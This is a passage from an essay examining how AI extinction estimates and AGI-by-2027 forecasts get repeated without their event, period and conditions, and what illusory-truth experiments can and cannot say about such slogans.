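Individual estimates lose their qualifiers even more easily, because a p(doom) is often just a name and a number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, lists several. They range from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios explains that some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, but it does not specify which meaning goes with each number. The list gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, followed by his comment that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

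Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction changes from one report to another. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives a range for extinction within three decades. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same range with no period. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which draws on Wikipedia's list of p(doom) values, gives 50%. These figures need not contradict each other. A person's own impression can differ from the estimate they settle on after giving weight to people who disagree, and a list has room for only one of the two.

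The table adds estimates from staff at AI companies, two of which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports. It also adds an estimate from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| Source of the estimate | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
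| Superforecasters (median of 88) | 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Three decades | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | One decade | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
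| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger's figure is close to the low end of Hinton's range but covers a third of the time. A 10% risk in each of three decades would total 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is above Hinton's range. The risk need not be constant, so this calculation only shows how much the period matters.

The condition matters as much. Let C stand for a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Then

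p(doom) = p(C) × p(doom | C) + p(not C) × p(doom | not C)

and Williams's 70% is only p(doom | C). Someone who accepted it, but thought C had an even chance and that the risk would otherwise be 10%, would have an overall p(doom) of 40%. An unconditional p(doom) therefore mixes a judgment about how dangerous AI is with a guess about whether people will act in time. Two people can agree completely about the danger and give very different numbers.

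Even the format of the answer can change people's estimates. The FAQ describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a reasonable defense of the surveys, but when a probability depends this much on the form of the question, people are not simply reporting an estimate they already hold.

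Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such questions are doing a careful risk analysis, and would prefer funding for research on each risk. AI Impacts agrees that the answers are rough, but defends asking for them. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys showed that this was false. Governments also have to decide how to treat AI before anyone has a reliable model of the risk, so they rely on guesses whether or not anyone writes them down.

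This is a better reason to ask many researchers the same question than to list famous people's numbers, which weren't chosen at random and answer different questions. A number is still more precise than a phrase like "serious risk", which could describe both 0.38% and 50% and so hide a large disagreement. But that precision is lost if people repeat the number without the event, the period and any conditions.

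### Two dates from one survey

Forecasts of when AI will match people have the same weakness. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116.

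The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that do every task better should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why it exists. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the labor question, respondents considered four particular jobs and tried to name one of the last that machines would take over, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. A sceptic quoting 2116 and an alarmed person quoting 2047 can both be citing the survey correctly.

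The form of the question also affected the answers here. People asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability of HLMI by certain years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns about such framing effects and about surveys that attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

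### "AGI by 2027" and "hitting a wall"

Researchers in the same survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so they already took that year seriously as a possibility before it became a slogan. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", a claim about what could happen. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Many people took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year (the mode) and that their medians were somewhat later.

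It is easy to confuse the most likely year for AGI to arrive with the year by which it will probably have arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% during 2027, 15% during 2028 and 10% during 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029. "AGI by 2027" would be a poor summary of this forecast, because it gives a 70% chance that AGI will come later.

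The sceptical slogan "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" also began with a more detailed proposal, which was much harder to repeat. It was the title of an essay that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in *Nautilus* in March 2022. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, the method behind language models. Marcus argued that these networks are unreliable in unusual cases, that making them larger might not keep improving them in the ways that matter, and that researchers should combine them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

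The slogan returned in November 2024, when news reports said that the leading companies were gaining less than they had hoped from larger training runs. Marcus saw this as confirmation, while Sam Altman posted "there is no wall". Both had evidence, since returns from one way of improving models can shrink while another, such as reinforcement learning, still works. The broad version of the slogan had failed by late 2026, because a method that had reached its limits in 2022 would not have produced the 3SUM algorithm or a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis four years later. Marcus's narrower advice has held up better, because Lean, which checked those results, manipulates symbols by explicit rules.

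### Crying wolf

People who worry about AI have a particular reason to be careful with dates. If 2027 ends without AGI, people who remember the slogan may discount the next warning, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf. The usual reply is that a wolf does come at the end of the fable, so the earlier false alarms were no evidence that the sheep were safe. A failed forecast does give people reason to trust the forecaster less, but it is only weak evidence about whether the danger exists.

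How much trust a forecaster should lose after a missed date depends on the probability they gave. Suppose the forecaster above, who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, has a rival who gave it 5%. If AGI does not arrive, someone who trusted them equally should multiply the odds in favor of the first by 0.70/0.95, a modest drop from 1 to about 0.74. If AGI does arrive, the odds rise to 0.30/0.05, or 6 to 1. A person who had said that AGI would certainly come by 2027 should lose much more trust if it doesn't, but the slogan makes that prediction sound like the 30% forecast.

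Forecasts can also be too cautious. The 2026 review of AGI forecasting describes a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, has already been proved. One event doesn't refute a 30% forecast either, but a sceptic who lists failed alarms should also include misses of this kind.

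Informed people still disagree about how soon AI will surpass people. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. That November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* explained Patel's change of mind. Patel now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Some of the gap between 2030 and 2040 is real disagreement, but some may exist because Patel's date is for matching experts and Erdil's is for automating all work. That difference separated the two dates in the 2023 survey by 69 years.

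## What the experiments can and cannot say about AI slogans

The idea that repetition distorts judgments about AI risk has already appeared in the debate. *Illusion of truth effect*, which Remmelt posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, is an entry from Forrest Landry's list of biases in evaluating extinction risks. It defines the effect and adds that, combined with biases such as the tendency to follow the crowd, it tends to lead to incorrect conclusions. It gives no evidence that this has happened with AI. The only commenter asks whether the bias would favour the view that developers can in principle keep AGI safe over the long term or the view that safe AGI is impossible. The answer depends on which claim a person has encountered more, because repetition raises the ratings of true and false statements alike.

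Morris (2026), in *VET*, offers a framework for comparing the claims on different sides. It sorts American media narratives by their views on whether AI is good or bad, how capable it is, and how fast it will advance. "Hype" and "doom" both assume powerful, fast-improving AI, but hype presents it as good and doom as bad. "Denial" treats AI as both bad and ineffective, and "normalcy" is the most moderate of the four. Morris warns that hype may lead people to trust current systems too much, and that doom may lead them to overestimate very unlikely events. These predictions about belief are plausible, but the framework classifies narratives and does not measure their effects on readers.

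None of the experiments discussed here tested whether repeating slogans about AI leads people to believe them. The closest ones used contested claims on other subjects.

### Climate, conspiracies and fake news

People who argue about AI usually have a view already, so it matters whether repetition works on claims they reject. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that tested this. Americans saw each claim for eight seconds. Some claims fitted climate science, some fitted climate scepticism and some were about the weather. After 15 minutes of other tasks, participants rated these claims and new ones on a six-point scale. The table gives the average ratings from participants who endorsed climate science.

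| Experiment | Claims | New | Repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (47 people) | Sceptical | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| | Scientific | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 |
| Second (110 people) | Sceptical | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 |
| | Scientific | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 |

The effect of repetition did not differ significantly between sceptical and scientific claims. In the second experiment, people who endorsed climate science rated sceptical claims they had seen once before about as true as new scientific claims. Even the 36 participants most worried about the climate rated sceptical claims as truer when repeated (3.50) than when new (2.97).

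This is the best evidence that a slogan could gain credibility among its opponents, but it comes from few people and few claims. Jiang and colleagues excluded 47 of 99 respondents in the first experiment and 77 of 197 in the second, for looking up answers or failing a check for bots. In the second experiment, each person rated only two old and two new sceptical claims. There were too few climate sceptics to test the effect in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a more confrontational presentation might increase resistance, and arguments about AI are often confrontational.

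Bowes and Fazio found much smaller effects, about half as large for conspiracy theories as for trivia. An earlier study had found an effect about four times larger for trivia than for conspiracy theories, but its conspiracy theories were less plausible than its trivia, which left less room for their ratings to change. Bowes and Fazio therefore matched the two kinds for plausibility and showed them to 296 American adults. The effects no longer differed significantly, but the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed, so it is better evidence that the effects are similar than that they are equal.

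Some of these conspiracy theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, were famous long before the experiment, so the "new" ones were not new to everyone. Tests of AI slogans would have the same problem. If reading "stochastic parrot" once more barely changes someone's rating, repetition may never have mattered, or it may have had its effect years earlier.

Familiarity can also make a claim look suspicious. In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) asked people whether statements had circulated as fake news on social media. People said yes more often about statements they had just read. Programming errors had affected these experiments, so Béna, Corneille and colleagues (2022) ran corrected versions in *Robustness Tests Replicate Corneille et al.'s (2020) Fake News by Repetition Effect*. In one, 160 people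 judged that 53% of repeated statements and 43% of new ones had been used as fake news. When the question did not mention social media, repetition made statements seem truer and did not make them seem more false.

Corneille and colleagues think that people usually take ease as a sign of truth, but take it as a sign of fake news on social media, where they expect false stories to spread. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Participants were asked whether a statement had circulated, and remembering it is a reason to say yes, whether or not they believe it. Either way, repeating an AI slogan might make it seem truer to people asked whether it is correct and more like propaganda to people asked whether it is hype.

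### Does knowing better help?

In 2015, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues reported in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition raised truth ratings even when a later knowledge test showed that participants knew better. They concluded that people sometimes rely on fluency despite having the relevant knowledge.

Whether this is right depends partly on which comes first, knowledge or fluency. Take a false statement. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the knowledge that refutes it, F the probability that they go by how easily it reads, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have neither to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, then

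P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If fluency comes first, then

P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of answering "true" then rises only from 5.5% to 6% if knowledge comes first, but from 14.5% to 24% if fluency comes first. The two accounts' predictions therefore differ most for people who know the subject well.

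The 2015 study favoured the second formula. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) refined both formulas and found that they performed about equally well on seven existing data sets. Two new experiments with 324 people favoured the first formula. In one, repetition had a smaller effect on obviously false statements than on plausible ones. In the other, a helpful hint before each statement made answers more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore probably gives partial protection against the effect.

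Both formulas assume that a person could remember the correct answer. Someone who knows that a language model found the 3SUM algorithm can use that fact against the claim that such models only repeat their training data. But nobody yet knows whether AI will cause human extinction, so there is no answer to remember. An expert knows more of the arguments about predictions like this, but may be just as susceptible to the effect of repetition as anyone else.

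The experiments also don't show that the other side is more gullible. *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) measured the effect in the same 166 people twice, about a week apart. About 64% showed it in each session, but the size of a person's effect in the first session did not predict its size in the second (r = 0.04). Because the measure was so unreliable, this result does not show whether susceptibility is a stable trait.

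Better designs can measure it. Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, reanalysed 32 studies using the formula

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

where γ compares real differences between people with the noise in single ratings, and L is the number of statements of each kind, old and new. At the median γ of 0.41, 20 statements of each kind give a reliability of 0.63, and it takes 36 to reach 0.75. The best results came from obscure trivia, which slogans are not. Until someone makes such measurements on people with different views of AI, there is no basis for saying that sceptics or alarmed people are more susceptible.

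### Facts, metaphors, probabilities and dates

Factual claims about AI are the closest to what psychologists have tested. For example, "Half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction" is either true or false, and most people cannot check it from memory. The trivia experiments give good reason to expect that reading it once before would make it seem somewhat truer to a person who is unsure. Any estimate of how much hundreds of readings over several years would add is extrapolation.

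"Stochastic parrot" is a phrase, so people can rate its truth only after someone turns it into a statement, such as "Language models are stochastic parrots." Two people may then give the statement the same rating while one is thinking of ability and the other of accountability. A higher rating after repetition might mean only that the phrase had begun to sound normal.

Measuring what people infer from the metaphor would be more informative. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, point out that believing something also means drawing conclusions from it and acting on it. As with the Tour de France statement described earlier, reading false statements in a true-or-false quiz shifted people's ratings of what those statements implied. The shift was about a third as large as when the researchers presented the statements as facts. If the parrot metaphor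 worked the same way, people who read it repeatedly would be less willing to accept that a language model had proved a new theorem. This prediction could be tested, but these experiments used claims about history, not metaphors.

A truth rating can be misleading when the sentence being rated states a probability. Suppose people repeatedly read "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction" and come to rate it as truer. Someone who had thought the chance was 1% may now be more worried, while someone who had thought it was 40% may be less worried. Or both may have kept their own estimates and become surer only that 10% is the usual figure. The experiments measured agreement with sentences, not the probabilities people hold. Even a change in estimates would not by itself show that repetition was responsible, because reading a number once can pull people's estimates towards it, an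 effect called anchoring.

A forecast such as "AGI by 2027" resembles the unverifiable statements in the meta-analysis, for which there is little data, but only until its date arrives and people can check it. Before then, news about AI can change how plausible the forecast seems, whereas trivia statements don't change between the first reading and the test. None of the experiments covered here tracked belief in a forecast as news came out and the date arrived.

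### Other reasons people believe a slogan

People who have often heard a slogan differ in other ways from people who have not. Someone who hears high p(doom) figures every week probably also has read the arguments for them, trusts some of the researchers who give them and has friends who agree. A programmer who has watched an AI agent finish a day's work has direct evidence of what AI can do, which may outweigh any number of repetitions of "just next-token prediction". A survey might find that people who had heard a slogan more often believed it more, but that would not show how much of their belief came from repetition.

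Group loyalty can be associated with much larger differences in belief than repetition produces. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used false claims from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about the pandemic. Among participants who had not seen the campaign posts, Republicans rated the claims 3.93 out of 6 on average and Democrats 2.01. Seeing the claims repeatedly in varied wording raised belief by only 0.13 of a point, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the parties does not measure loyalty alone, because Republicans and Democrats read different news and may have seen the claims a different number of times before the study.

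Trust in experts is different, because it can be a good reason for belief. Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* cites research in which people became more likely to accept that humans cause climate change after reading that scientists overwhelmingly agree. Someone who raises their p(doom) after learning what AI researchers said in a survey is responding to evidence, even if it is weak, and not showing the illusory truth effect. The effect becomes relevant if reading about the same survey a fifth time raises the estimate again.

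### When repetition is evidence

Hearing a claim again should change a person's mind if the new report contains new information. Suppose that someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that a certain kind of report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. Each such report doubles the odds. Three independent reports give

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

or odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If two of the three are copies of the first, only one doubling is justified, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 67%. A reader who counts the copies as separate reports will be much too confident.

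Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the others. Many reports are only partly independent. People who check a claim before repeating it add information, because they pass on true claims more often than false ones. If they check it against their own evidence and pass on 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, their repetition doubles the odds that the claim is true, just as a new report would. Their repetition adds no information if they pass on everything they like the sound of.

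Tristan Harris, Max Tegmark and Yuval Noah Harari, for example, all repeated the answers to one survey question. AI Impacts' larger survey in 2023 was new evidence, though not fully independent, since the same group asked much the same questions. The language models that Kauk questioned were probably closer to copies than to independent sources.

When people meet a claim at different times, they do not seem to distinguish well between one source repeating it and several sources making it. Pillai and Fazio ran three experiments with 718 people in all. In the first, 262 people saw true news headlines three times, either in the same words or in three versions from different news outlets. In the second, either one social media user or several shared each headline. The third combined both kinds of variation. Repetition raised belief by a similar amount whether or not the wording and source varied.

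Pillai and Fazio also cite work in which people were more confident in a claim made by several independent sources than in one repeated by a single source. Those participants read the reports together, so they could compare them. On a social media feed, people would have to remember who said what among many unrelated posts, which may be why they failed to discount repetition from a single source.

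Repetition can also change what people think others believe. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It*, a preprint, reports that seeing false content increased people's belief that others accepted it, by as much as it increased their own belief. This could affect a debate about AI even if nobody's own view changed, because people may keep quiet or go along with a position they wrongly think most others hold.

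Dash and colleagues tested whether AI could strengthen this impression by rewording a message. Their 1,200 participants saw ten posts about each campaign. In one group, seven of the ten repeated the campaign's message word for word. In another, seven were ChatGPT paraphrases of the message, and a control group saw neither. Compared with the control group, the paraphrases made participants think more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim, while the exact copies had no significant effect. But the paraphrases and the copies did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not show that paraphrasing works better.

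Neither version significantly increased belief across all participants. Dash and colleagues suggest this is because most people already thought the claims false and because participants did not rate new and repeated claims side by side. People also rarely see new and repeated AI slogans side by side, so this result may be a better guide to ordinary life than the larger effects from trivia experiments.

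### How to test AI slogans directly

A direct test could use equal numbers of sceptical and alarmed claims of each kind: facts, metaphors, probabilities and forecasts. Researchers could use Morris's framework to draw them from all four narratives. A separate group would rate the claims' plausibility beforehand, so that the researchers could match the two sides as Bowes and Fazio matched conspiracies with trivia. Because the famous slogans are already familiar, the study should also include newly written ones with similar meanings, such as another metaphor for a system that recombines text without understanding it.

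Participants would report their views on AI, and how much they use it, a week before the experiment so that the questions did not put them on guard during it. The researchers would then randomly assign which claims each person saw and whether they saw them one, three or nine times over several days. Participants would sort the claims by topic instead of judging their truth, because judging a claim's truth when they first see it nearly removes the effect.

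To separate repetition from other causes of belief, some participants would see the claim alone, others would see it with an argument, and others with the name of an expert who holds it. Two more groups would each see three reports side by side, from independent sources in one group and copied from a single source in the other, to test whether people can tell the difference when the sources are clear. Another group would rate the claims without having seen any of them before, a comparison that experiments have rarely made.

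Besides rating how true each claim is, participants would estimate the probability of extinction by a stated year and when AI will reach a defined level. They would also rate statements that the slogans imply, estimate how many people agree with each claim, and say whether it sounds like propaganda. They would answer again a month later, and the researchers would then tell them which claims were false.

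The study would need about 880 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference in the effect between sceptical and alarmed claims, if that difference were as small as the one between conspiracies and trivia in Bowes and Fazio's data. Comparing sceptical people with alarmed people would require more participants. To find out whether some people are more susceptible to the effect, the researchers could add a separate test with obscure trivia, for which individual differences are easier to measure.

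If fluency is the main cause, repeating a bare slogan should raise its truth ratings on both sides of the debate, including among people who disagree with it. If group loyalty matters more, each side's ratings should rise mainly for its own slogans. Repeating "10%" should move people's own estimates toward 10%, whether they started higher or lower, and nine readings should move them more than one. If truth ratings rise but estimates and inferences stay the same, repetition has made the slogans sound more acceptable without changing what people expect from AI.
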